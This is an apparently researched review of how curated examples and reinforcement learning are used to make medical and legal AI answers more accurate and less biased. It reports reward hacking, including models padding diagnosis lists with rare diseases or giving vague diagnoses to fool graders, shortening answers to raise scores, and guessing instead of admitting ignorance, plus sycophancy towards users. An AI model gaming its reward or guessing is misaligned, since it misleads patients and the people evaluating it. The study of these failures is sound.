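# Reinforcement learning and curated data for safer, more accurate AI answers in medicine and law

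## What goes wrong in medical and legal answers, and how models are trained

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people now ask them questions they would once have asked a doctor or a lawyer. Many of the answers are good, but others contain invented facts or citations, or change with the sex or race of the person concerned, and a few would harm someone who acted on them. Developers try to reduce these faults after the model's first round of training, using curated data and reinforcement learning (RL). Curated data are examples that experts or automatic checks have written, selected or corrected for a purpose. In RL, the model produces answers and training shifts it towards those that score higher, so the results depend heavily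 on how the answers are scored.

### Hallucination, bias and unsafe output

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although it is false or the model's sources do not support it. These are separate failures. A statement is factually accurate if it agrees with the best available evidence, whatever the model cites. It is faithful if the source the model cites or was given supports it, even if the statement is false.

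Two legal answers show that being correct is different from being supported by the cited source. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of commercial legal research tools, describes a hypothetical answer that says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*. The answer states the law correctly, but *Miranda* concerns police questioning and doesn't support it. The second answer is a real one from Lexis+ AI, a tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis. It gave the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The answer linked to a real case that describes the *Casey* standard and had not been overruled. The tool followed its source but got the law wrong, and a lawyer who checked only that the cited case existed would have missed the error.

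*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a medical example in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of the article says that the regulator rejected it. The summary is both unfaithful to the article and false. A model can also make errors when it isn't working from a document. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Kim, Jeong and colleagues give the example of a model recommending "Penmerol", a drug that does not exist.

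Published hallucination rates are hard to compare because "hallucination" has no settled meaning. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality from faithfulness, much as above. Kim and colleagues count any misleading medical content, including biased and dangerous answers. Vendors have used narrower definitions. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which Magesh and colleagues found true only in that the links led to real documents. They point out that a tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

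A model is biased when its answers differ by a person's group, such as sex, race, age or income, even though the facts that should decide the case are the same. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details. The models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for others, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, and one of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication.

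*Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) asked four models how to divide the children's time in an invented divorce case under Czech family law that included one damaging fact about one parent. When that fact was that the parent had repeatedly hurt the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the violent parent an average of 27% of the time under the name Adam and 68% under the name Eve. With the neutral labels Parent1 and Parent2, the figures were 29% and 30%, so the names probably caused the difference. The gap between Adam and Eve was 20 percentage points for GPT-5 nano, 6 for Llama 3.3 and less than 1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results are preliminary, since each average comes from at most twenty runs and the study did no significance tests. It is also odd that a violent parent would get more than half the time under any name. Some answers may have stated the other parent's share,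 but the study did not keep most of the raw text needed to check.

Models can also answer differently depending on who asks. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, added real conversations between people and chatbots before identical yes-or-no questions. On a little under half of the medical questions, Llama 3's answers to Black and White users differed by a statistically significant margin. That share overstates the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers picked the questions on which each model was least certain. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran that used applications for jobs, loans and medical triage differing only by name. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction.

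An output is unsafe when acting on it exposes a person to a serious risk that a competent professional would have avoided. In one error that Kim and colleagues collect, a model recommended tetracycline for a woman who was 28 weeks pregnant and had a fever and suspected Lyme disease. Doctors avoid this antibiotic in pregnancy, and amoxicillin would have been safe and effective. In another of their examples, the patient has a severe penicillin allergy, which makes amoxicillin dangerous. A comparable legal error would be telling a tenant that she can ignore an eviction summons, when a court may rule against her simply because she failed to appear. An answer can also be unsafe without saying anything false if it leaves out an important warning.

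### Why these two fields are difficult

People who ask medical or legal questions often can't check the answers. Kim and colleagues note that errors in medical answers tend to use correct clinical vocabulary and sound logical, so it takes an expert to spot them. Harašta and colleagues observe that a chatbot may be a layperson's first or only source on a legal problem. Lawyers can check, but it is slow because they have to open and read each citation, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. Judges have already penalised some lawyers who skipped this and cited cases in filings that a chatbot had made up.

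The right answer also changes over time. Thirty years of legal writing treats *Casey* as good law, and a model trained on that writing has far less text saying the case was overruled. Czech law used to distinguish several forms of parental care after a divorce, but since 1 January 2026 judges have instead set the share of time a child spends with each parent. Clinical guidelines also go out of date, and a model's training text doesn't include revisions published after it was collected.

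Some medical and legal questions have no single right answer. Judges develop case law one opinion at a time, and Magesh and colleagues stress that there may be no set of documents that settles a new point. Physicians can also disagree about the same patient. Anyone who wants to reward a model for correct answers to such questions must first decide whose view counts as correct.

Finally, average scores hide the most serious errors. A model that gives safe dosing advice 999 times in 1,000 has an excellent score, but it would still give a thousand dangerous answers to a million such questions.

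One remedy is retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to use in its answer. Usually, a search system converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds documents with similar numbers, and gives their text to the model along with the question. If a user asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the model can then read the year in a retrieved document instead of relying on memory.

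Retrieval helps, though less than vendors claimed. In the test by Magesh and colleagues, three retrieval-based legal tools from early 2024 hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, a lower rate than GPT-4 without documents. This is partly because a document with similar wording can still be legally irrelevant if it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or year. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI produced a real case in which the plaintiff was named William Luther and a different judge wrote the opinion. Better search would have helped, but so would a model more likely to respond that it had no information about such a judge, which has to come from training.

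### From pretraining to preferences

The first stage of training, pretraining, adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast collection of text. Pretraining does not separate true continuations from merely plausible ones, such as a made-up case name in the correct citation format.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example answers that the model learns to imitate. A physician might write a reply to the question about Lyme disease that recommends amoxicillin, explains why tetracycline is a bad idea in pregnancy, and says when to seek urgent care. After training on many such examples, the model answers similarly. However, someone has to write the examples, and imitation alone doesn't teach the model which departures from them would be harmless and which would be dangerous.

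Comparing answers is easier than writing them. In the next step people see two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and developers train a reward model on these pairs. It is a second model, and its output is a score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to question $x$. The usual assumption is that the probability of preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends on the difference between their scores:

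$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training sets the scores so that these probabilities fit the choices people made.

Reinforcement learning then uses the score. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model under training gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the model from which training started, usually the one that came out of SFT. The general objective is to maximise

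$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected reward over the model's own answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those same answers, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Without it, training for high scores will push the model toward unfamiliar answers that the reward model scores too highly.

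Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to a similar place without a separate reward model. The objective above has a known solution, in which the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turned round, this says that the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a quantity that depends only on the question. When one compares two answers to the same question that quantity cancels, and one can put the rest straight into the preference formula. Write $d(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for how far training has raised the log probability of answer $y$. Training then minimises

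$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w)-d(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Training widens the gap between the probabilities the model gives to the better and the worse answer, relative to the gap it started with. This method is simpler than RL and takes less computation. In its basic form, the model learns only from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas RL keeps scoring new answers that the model produces as it changes.

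### Scoring answers against each other

Many of the RL experiments in medicine and law use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, needs an additional model, often about as large as the one in training, to estimate how good an answer one should expect. GRPO drops it. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, and the group itself supplies the yardstick. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

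$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. It keeps the steps small by limiting how much each update can gain from changing the probabilities, and it applies the KL penalty as before.

Suppose the model answers the Lyme disease question four times. The first and fourth answers recommend amoxicillin and get a reward of 1, while the second and third recommend tetracycline and get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one of the four answers were right, it would get +1.73 and each of the others −0.58, so a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. These figures use the version of the standard deviation that divides by four. Conventions differ, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, and the version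 that divides by three would give ±0.87 in the first example.

If all four answers recommend tetracycline, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that a group with equal rewards contributes almost nothing to training, however many of its answers are wrong. This method therefore cannot by itself correct a dangerous error that the model makes every time. Someone first has to supply a better example, or a reward that scores the worst answers lower than other bad ones.

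When the reward comes at the end of an answer, every token in it gets the same advantage, so if a reply picks the right drug for an invented reason, the reason gets as much credit as the drug.

### Reward hacking

All these methods reinforce whatever the reward measures. In mathematics, the reward can measure whether an answer matches the known solution, which is close to what one wants. In medicine and law, it nearly always measures a stand-in, such as a rater's preference or the number of supported claims. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. This can happen without any intent, because if long, confident answers happen to score well, training will produce them.

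The result is often a mixture of reward hacking and real progress. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used another language model to split each long answer into single claims and check them against a reference text. An answer received the full point for accuracy only if the reference text supported every claim. On a test of faithfulness to a given document, the share of one model's answers with no unsupported claims rose from 35% to 79%. But the number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 5.4, despite a small penalty for thin answers.

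Shorter answers alone would account for part of that gain. If errors were independent, a model that got 85% of its claims right would write an error-free answer 10% of the time with fourteen claims and 44% of the time with five. The share of correct claims also rose, from 85% to 94%, although the language model that graded this test had also assigned the rewards in training. A patient might well prefer a shorter, more accurate answer, unless it left out an important warning, such as one about pregnancy.

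Wang and colleagues trained their model without a KL penalty. Such a penalty measures only the distance from the starting model, so it would have kept the model closer to its original behavior, both good and bad.

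## Expert-written examples and preference pairs, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Google's Flan-PaLM model did well on medical exams but answered patients' questions poorly. It had 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Google had already fine-tuned it to follow many kinds of instructions. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MedQA, a multiple-choice test in the style of the US medical licensing exam, above the usual pass mark. But clinicians who read its answers to everyday health questions judged that about 30% could lead to harm.

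### Med-PaLM

The researchers' first remedy was a small set of very good answers. According to the preprint *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), they asked five clinicians in the US and UK to answer health questions that people commonly search for or had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. The clinicians threw out any question they felt they couldn't answer ideally, for instance because nobody knows the answer, which left 40 examples.

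The researchers used prompt tuning because full SFT of such a large model would have been expensive, as would getting clinicians to write enough examples for it. Prompt tuning puts a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) in front of each question, as if it were text, and adjusts these vectors until the model's answers resemble the clinicians'. The model's own parameters stay the same, so any improvement in the resulting system, Med-PaLM, had to come from better use of what the model had already learned in pretraining.

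*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, compared answers by Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and clinicians to 140 new questions. A panel of nine other clinicians rated the answers without knowing their source, and five people with no medical background rated how helpful the answers were.

| Share of answers that ... | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
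|---|---|---|---|
| agree with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| omit important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contain inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| contain information that is wrong or inapplicable for some group of patients | 7.9% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| are helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

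These are large changes for 40 examples, and because both models share the same parameters, the comparison isolates the effect of the tuning fairly well. But the test was small, only one clinician rated each answer, and the harm figures are guesses about what might happen if someone acted on an answer. The figures on groups of patients are weak evidence about bias, since most of the questions didn't mention any group.

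In the row on incorrect content, the rate rose from 16.1% to 18.7% after the tuning. That is a difference of about four answers out of 140 and could easily be chance, but the gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians is too large to be chance. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the tuning taught the model to write more detailed answers, which omit less but have more room for mistakes. A single rating of the whole answer will often miss these mistakes. For example, an answer about ear pain can agree with medical consensus overall and give sound advice on when to see a doctor, but still get one of the causes wrong.

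Google's next model, Med-PaLM 2, used much more data, though most of it wasn't expert prose. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a newer base model on 193,000 exam questions and 64 examples of long answers. They made the long answers a quarter of the training mixture, so each appeared about a thousand times as often as the average exam question. In head-to-head comparisons on 1,066 consumer questions, physicians preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria. On questions designed to provoke harmful or biased answers, raters found a low risk of harm in 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 79.4% of Med-PaLM's. It is unclear how much the examples contributed to these results, because the base model had changed too.

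### What preference training rewards besides truth

General-purpose chatbots instead learned mostly from people's choices between pairs of answers. A reward model is trained on which answer raters chose but not on their reasons, so anything that sways them affects its scores. A rater without medical training may not know whether tetracycline is safe in pregnancy, but can see that one answer is longer, sounds more certain, or agrees with what the user already thought. Such agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, is a danger in medicine. A user who writes that his chest pain is surely just heartburn may like an answer that says he is right, even though it could harm him.

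The effect of length is easy to measure. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers. They then used DPO to make it better at following instructions, with the model itself, rather than human raters, picking the better answer in each pair. By the usual standard this worked, since an automatic grader preferred the new model's answers to the old one's 73% of the time, but the new answers on that test were also 64% longer.

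The researchers tested how accuracy had changed by asking for biographies of 183 people and running them through FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and checks each against Wikipedia. The average biography now had 24.6 correct claims, up from 21.1, but also 35.0 false ones, up from 26.8. The number of false claims also rose on two other sets of factual questions, while the share of correct claims rose slightly on one and fell slightly on the other.

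The pairs in that experiment came from a model's judgements. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, trained on human preferences, did worse on the same biographies, with 23.4 correct claims and 43.6 false ones. Meta's training data also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show whether people would have judged the pairs better than the model did, but it does make it seem unlikely that human raters were reliably catching false claims.

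### How correct examples can cause hallucination

Training on expert-checked answers is the natural alternative if preferences are a poor guide to truth, but even correct answers can contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. Training it on such answers may teach it to state things it has no basis for, and it could then do the same on questions where nobody has supplied the right facts.

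Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea with short factual questions. They first put each question to a version of Google's PaLM 2 170 times, varying the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. For example, when asked where Benedict is located, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County, which is correct. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

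The model learned the unknown facts slowly. When its accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown facts barely reduced accuracy. With longer training, the model learned more of them and became less accurate as a result. In the extreme case, where the training set contained only unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stop to 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the model had answered reliably before any fine-tuning, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

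A simple equation fitted the results well. If $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set, then

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

A model that has fully learned a set of known facts should therefore score about 44%, and one that has fully learned a set of half known and half unknown facts about 36%. The harm also spread, to a lesser degree, to kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. For example, training on unknown facts about where places are can make a model more likely to invent an answer about who founded a company. A possible reason, according to later work summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that after a model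 learns a new fact, it gives the words of the answer a higher probability even where they are irrelevant. A model taught that one place is in Hubbard County would then start giving "Hubbard County" as the location of other places.

Training only on what a model already knows best is apparently not the best approach. Gekhman and colleagues got their best overall result, 43.6%, from facts that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, against 40.5% from facts it always got right. They could also prevent most of the damage by stopping early, by removing the unknown facts, or by keeping those questions but changing their answers to "I don't know". With half the training set relabelled this way, the model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Across all the questions, that works out to 36% correct, down from 43%, and 22% wrong, down from 57%. In medical advice,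 avoiding that many wrong answers is probably worth losing some correct ones.

These findings come from one model giving short answers to trivia questions, and they might not hold for longer medical answers. The developers of Llama 3 acted on them by keeping their fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining. This is a problem for medicine and law, where the facts one most wants to add, such as a new guideline or a recent ruling, are the ones that pretraining missed. Fine-tuning seems to be a slow and risky way to add them, while retrieval at least gives the model the new text when it answers.

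Experiments with longer texts had similar results. Lin and colleagues had a small version of Llama 2 write biographies with and without retrieved documents. With the documents, 55% of its claims were correct, compared with 39% without them. But after the researchers fine-tuned the model on the more accurate biographies, only 36% of the claims it made without documents were correct, slightly less than the 38% after fine-tuning on its own unaided biographies.

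DPO made this far worse. With the retrieval-based biographies as the better answers and the unaided ones as the worse, accuracy fell to 23.5%, and the average biography contained 35 false claims. This was probably because the two kinds of text differed in style as well as in truth, so training could widen the gap between them by making the model write as if it still had a document to consult. Only one version beat the original model, with 41.6% accuracy. It used the model's own unaided answers on both sides of each pair, ranked by FActScore.

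### FactTune

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had introduced that last method, FactTune, in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. It is appealing because nobody has to write or rate anything. By hand, a professional takes about nine minutes to check one short biography, according to a figure they cite.

1. A small language model writes ten short biographies of each of 296 people. For the medical version, it writes six answers to each of 900 questions about common conditions, such as what the symptoms of a stroke are.
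2. GPT-3.5 splits every answer into single claims.
3. A second small model, which its developers had fine-tuned for fact-checking, looks for support for each claim in the relevant Wikipedia article. The score of an answer $y$ is the share of its claims that have support:

$$s(y)=\frac{\text{number of supported claims in } y}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

4. For every two answers to the same question, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred answer and the other the rejected one. Ties drop out. Ten answers make 45 pairs and six make 15, so each version has at most about 13,500 pairs.
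5. The model goes through SFT on all the sampled answers and then DPO on the pairs.

Suppose Wikipedia supports eight of the ten claims in one answer about stroke and three of the five in another. The answers score 0.8 and 0.6, so DPO shifts the model towards the first. The method uses Wikipedia only during training.

The researchers also tried a version that needs no reference text. They turned each claim into a question, put it to a model 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. This relies on models answering more consistently about facts they have learned well. It would fail for a mistake that the model makes every time, such as repeating a popular medical myth.

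With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the Wikipedia version improved on SFT alone in both tasks. False claims per biography fell from 5.2 to 2.0, and correct ones rose from 12.2 to 17.1. In medical answers, false claims fell from 6.8 to 3.5 and correct ones rose from 11.8 to 12.5, which raised the share of correct claims from 64% to 78%. The method without a reference reached 70%. Meta's chat version, which was trained on human preferences, was no more accurate on these medical questions than the model with SFT alone, at 64%.

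Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to build the training pairs and to grade the results, which risked reward hacking. They therefore hired people to check answers from an older Llama model against Wikipedia. These checkers also found improvement on the medical questions, from 66% to 84% correct, so the model had not merely learned to fool the automatic checker. Their check can't show that the answers were medically sound, because they weren't selected for medical expertise and relied on Wikipedia, as FActScore had.

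The gain was much smaller when the researchers started from Llama 2's chat version, which is closer to what people use. On medical questions, the share of correct claims rose only from 64% to 68%, and false claims per answer fell only from 5.5 to 5.25. The tuned models also wrote more stiffly, and some biographies no longer told events in order. All of these models were small.

A more basic weakness for medicine is that the score counts every claim equally. An answer that gets nine harmless facts right and a drug's dose wrong scores 0.9, which beats a vaguer answer that gets four out of five harmless facts right and doesn't mention a dose. The score also doesn't penalise omissions. Correct claims increased in the experiments with Llama 2, but the score doesn't require this. And DPO raises the probability of the whole preferred answer, including its false claims. *Mask-DPO* (2025), a later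 refinement, addresses this by judging factuality within an answer instead of scoring it as a whole. Its evaluation uses FActScore as a second measure, because a different checker had labelled the training data.

Lin and colleagues also found that training for facts alone made the model do worse on the general test. Their larger Llama 2 made 23.9 false claims per biography after DPO on factual pairs, compared with 35.0 after DPO on ordinary preferences, but it won only 41% of general-test comparisons with the ordinarily trained model. Their solution, FLAME, first separates requests that call for facts, such as a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. SFT uses the model's own answers for factual requests, to avoid teaching it unfamiliar facts, and the human-written answers for the rest. DPO then uses both ordinary preference pairs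 and factual pairs.

The resulting model won 51% of comparisons on the general test. It cut false claims per biography to 28.5 and raised correct ones slightly to 25.9, so its average biography still had more false claims than true ones. Part of the improvement came from saying less about obscure people. When asked about the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the ordinarily trained model gave a detailed account full of errors, while the FLAME model gave a relatively short answer.

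### Do medical models hallucinate less than general ones?

By 2023 it was already doubtful that a model needed special medical training to answer medical questions well. Med-PaLM 2 scored up to 86.5% on MedQA, but Singhal and colleagues report that the base version of GPT-4, which had no such training, scored 86.1%. The difference is about five of the test's 1,273 questions.

Kim and colleagues found that general models even outperformed medical ones. They tested 11 models on seven tasks designed to bring out medical hallucinations. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. In another part of the study, models answered questions about case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which required them to put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. Physicians marked the errors in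 these answers and rated how dangerous each one was. One answer wrongly listed an irregular pulse among a patient's findings in the emergency department.

The two groups of models differed in much more than their training data, so the two medians are not enough to conclude that medical training makes models hallucinate more. The medical models in the study included Meditron and Med-Alpaca, both from 2023, whereas the general ones included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were new when the study first appeared in March 2025. In describing their results on one hallucination benchmark, Kim and colleagues grouped the medical models with the "previous models" that started from a low level. The newer models started higher and gained a little more when told to reason step by step. Medical training could still increase hallucination, and the work on unknown facts suggests how, since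 medical texts are full of details that a general model may not have learned.

The groups also differed in model size, which alone can produce a gap like this. In the Med-PaLM preprint, the smallest version of PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, got 25.7% on MedQA, about what guessing would give. The version with 540 billion got 58.9%. Neither had any special medical training, and the 33-point difference is larger than the 25 points between Kim and colleagues' medians. Exam accuracy differs from freedom from hallucination, but it would be surprising if size affected only one of them.

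A fairer test compares models of the same size or, better still, one model before and after medical training. The same preprint lists two models with 2.7 billion parameters each. PubMedGPT, trained only on biomedical papers and abstracts, got 50.3% on MedQA, and the general model GPT-Neo got 33.3%. Medical text therefore probably helps a small model, although these two came from different developers and differed in other ways as well. Flan-PaLM, a general model two hundred times their size, beat both. In before-and-after comparisons, clinicians judged Flan-PaLM's answers much safer after training on Med-PaLM's examples, and training on FactTune's medical pairs reduced false claims. In both cases the training mostly drew on what the model could already produce and was not meant to teach it a large body of new medicine.

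The reason for the gap may not have mattered much to a hospital choosing a model in early 2025, and a recent general model was the better choice. A developer deciding whether to train that general model further on medical data needs a different experiment that starts from a single model and changes only the data.

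## Rewarding correct final answers, and the fabricated reasons that followed

In 2024 OpenAI's o1 showed how much RL could improve a model that reasons at length before it answers. Most attempts to copy it used mathematics problems, where a program can compare the final answer with the known solution. This check gives a verifiable reward, which doesn't increase when an answer is longer or more flattering. Medicine has fewer questions with one known answer, but medical exams contain many of them.

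### Exam questions with a checkable answer

In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA, a collection in the style of Indian medical entrance exams. They dropped questions that were short, that three small models all answered correctly, or that might have more than one right answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote the rest as open questions, because a model can guess when it is given four options. That left 40,000 problems. One describes a 51-year-old man with worsening breathlessness, an irregular heartbeat and an enlarged heart, and asks for the most likely cause. The reference answer is chronic supraventricular tachycardia, a long-lasting fast heart rhythm.

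GPT-4o also served as the automatic grader, which the researchers call a verifier. It compared the model's final answer with the reference answer and returned true or false. A simple text match would have marked "heart attack" wrong when the reference answer was "myocardial infarction".

Training had two stages, each with about half of the problems:

1. GPT-4o reasoned through a problem and answered it. If the grader rejected the answer, GPT-4o tried again with a strategy picked at random, such as taking a new approach or going back to an earlier step. The researchers discarded problems that it still couldn't solve after three rounds of this. GPT-4o then rewrote each successful search, wrong turns included, as one continuous train of thought with words like "hmm" and "wait". Meta's Llama 3.1 learned to imitate these texts through SFT.
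2. In the RL stage, the model worked on the remaining problems. It got a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 if it skipped the reasoning, minus the usual KL penalty.

The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.4% on seven sets of medical and biological questions before this training, 59.8% after SFT and 63.9% after RL. On MedQA, most of the gain came from imitating GPT-4o, with the score rising from 58.7% to 69.0% after SFT and 72.6% after RL. But on the health questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder general exam, SFT added less than one point and RL more than five.

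Selecting only problems with checkable answers removes much of what makes medicine hard. The training set excludes questions with two defensible answers. It also excludes requests for advice, where leaving out a warning can matter more than naming the disease. The grader ignores the reasoning, so invented reasons don't lower the score. An answer of "I don't know" presumably gets the same 0.1 as a wrong guess, so training doesn't discourage guessing.

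### Calculations and diagnoses

Calculations suit the method even better, because a program can produce both the question and the answer. The generator in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) picks one of about 700 medical formulas and scoring scales, draws random values from permitted ranges, writes them into a short patient description and computes the result. The reward is 1 if the model's answer matches that result, within 1% for formulas, and 0 otherwise.

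Doctors use the Cockcroft–Gault formula for kidney function, for example, to set drug doses. For a 60-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1 mg/dL, it gives 80 mL per minute. Any answer from 79.2 to 80.8 gets a reward of 1. Answers of 82 and 800 both get 0, although only 800 is likely to lead to a dangerous dose.

After RL on 10,000 generated cases, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 got 40.8% of the test calculations right, up from 25.4%. The best untrained model, seven times as large, got 31.1%. A 7-billion-parameter version improved only from 13.1% to 15.6%, even though its training also included 17,000 mathematics problems. Untrained models failed mostly by using the wrong formula or rule, an error that became much rarer after training. Mao and colleagues still list unit conversion and rules with several conditions as weak points. The training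 and test cases came from the same generator, so they are much tidier than real medical notes. The larger trained model still got about six in ten calculations wrong, while an ordinary calculator gets them all right once someone has chosen the formula and entered the values.

Diagnosis is harder to reduce to one checkable answer, since doctors begin with several candidates and order tests to narrow them down. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 959 pathology cases to work this way. The model lists possible diagnoses and requests tests, receives results, and then commits to a diagnosis. A reward of 1 for any list that included the right disease would favor long lists. The researchers therefore made the reward depend on the position $i$ of the right diagnosis in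 a list of $n$:

$$R_d=\frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-j/\tau}}$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how steeply the reward falls with position. For the opening list, $\tau$ is 0.8, so a correct diagnosis earns 0.73 at the top of a list of three, 0.21 in second place and 0.06 in third. A correct diagnosis on its own earns 1. The researchers raised $\tau$ to 1.5 once test results were available, which penalizes long lists more.

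Models still cheated by adding rare diseases to every case, because one was occasionally right, or by giving categories so broad that the automatic grader accepted them. Hua and colleagues responded by penalizing vague diagnoses and those that contradict the case, such as a disease that the patient's sex rules out. They treated a diagnosis as too vague if it also fit most of the wrong diagnoses that the original case report had considered.

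With the ranked reward, the final diagnosis was right in 38.2% of cases, compared with 31.4% for a plain 0 or 1 reward, and the opening lists shrank from 9.6 diagnoses to 7.4. The right disease appeared in 64.8% of the trained model's opening lists and 62.4% of those from an untrained model ten times its size, but the larger model did better on the final diagnosis, at 45.0%. The patients' test results are a weak point because another model, DeepSeek-R1, generated many of them with access to the true diagnosis, and about 15% of its simulated results were wrong.

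### Questions that have no answer

All these rewards are designed for questions that can be answered. Patients often leave out something essential, such as a child's weight when they ask about the dose of a medicine, and a good doctor would ask for it. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that rewarding correct answers can train models out of this caution.

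Researchers used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to make competition mathematics problems unsolvable. In one problem, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive numbers, and the solver must find it from the average of those left. The altered version omits where the set begins. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that the set had 18 numbers and answered 37.

Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After RL on ordinary problems, refusals fell sharply in all four models tested, by more than 80% in the worst cases, and no model then refused more than 2% of the altered problems. Refusals fell because they received a reward of 0, the same as wrong answers, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right had a higher average reward.

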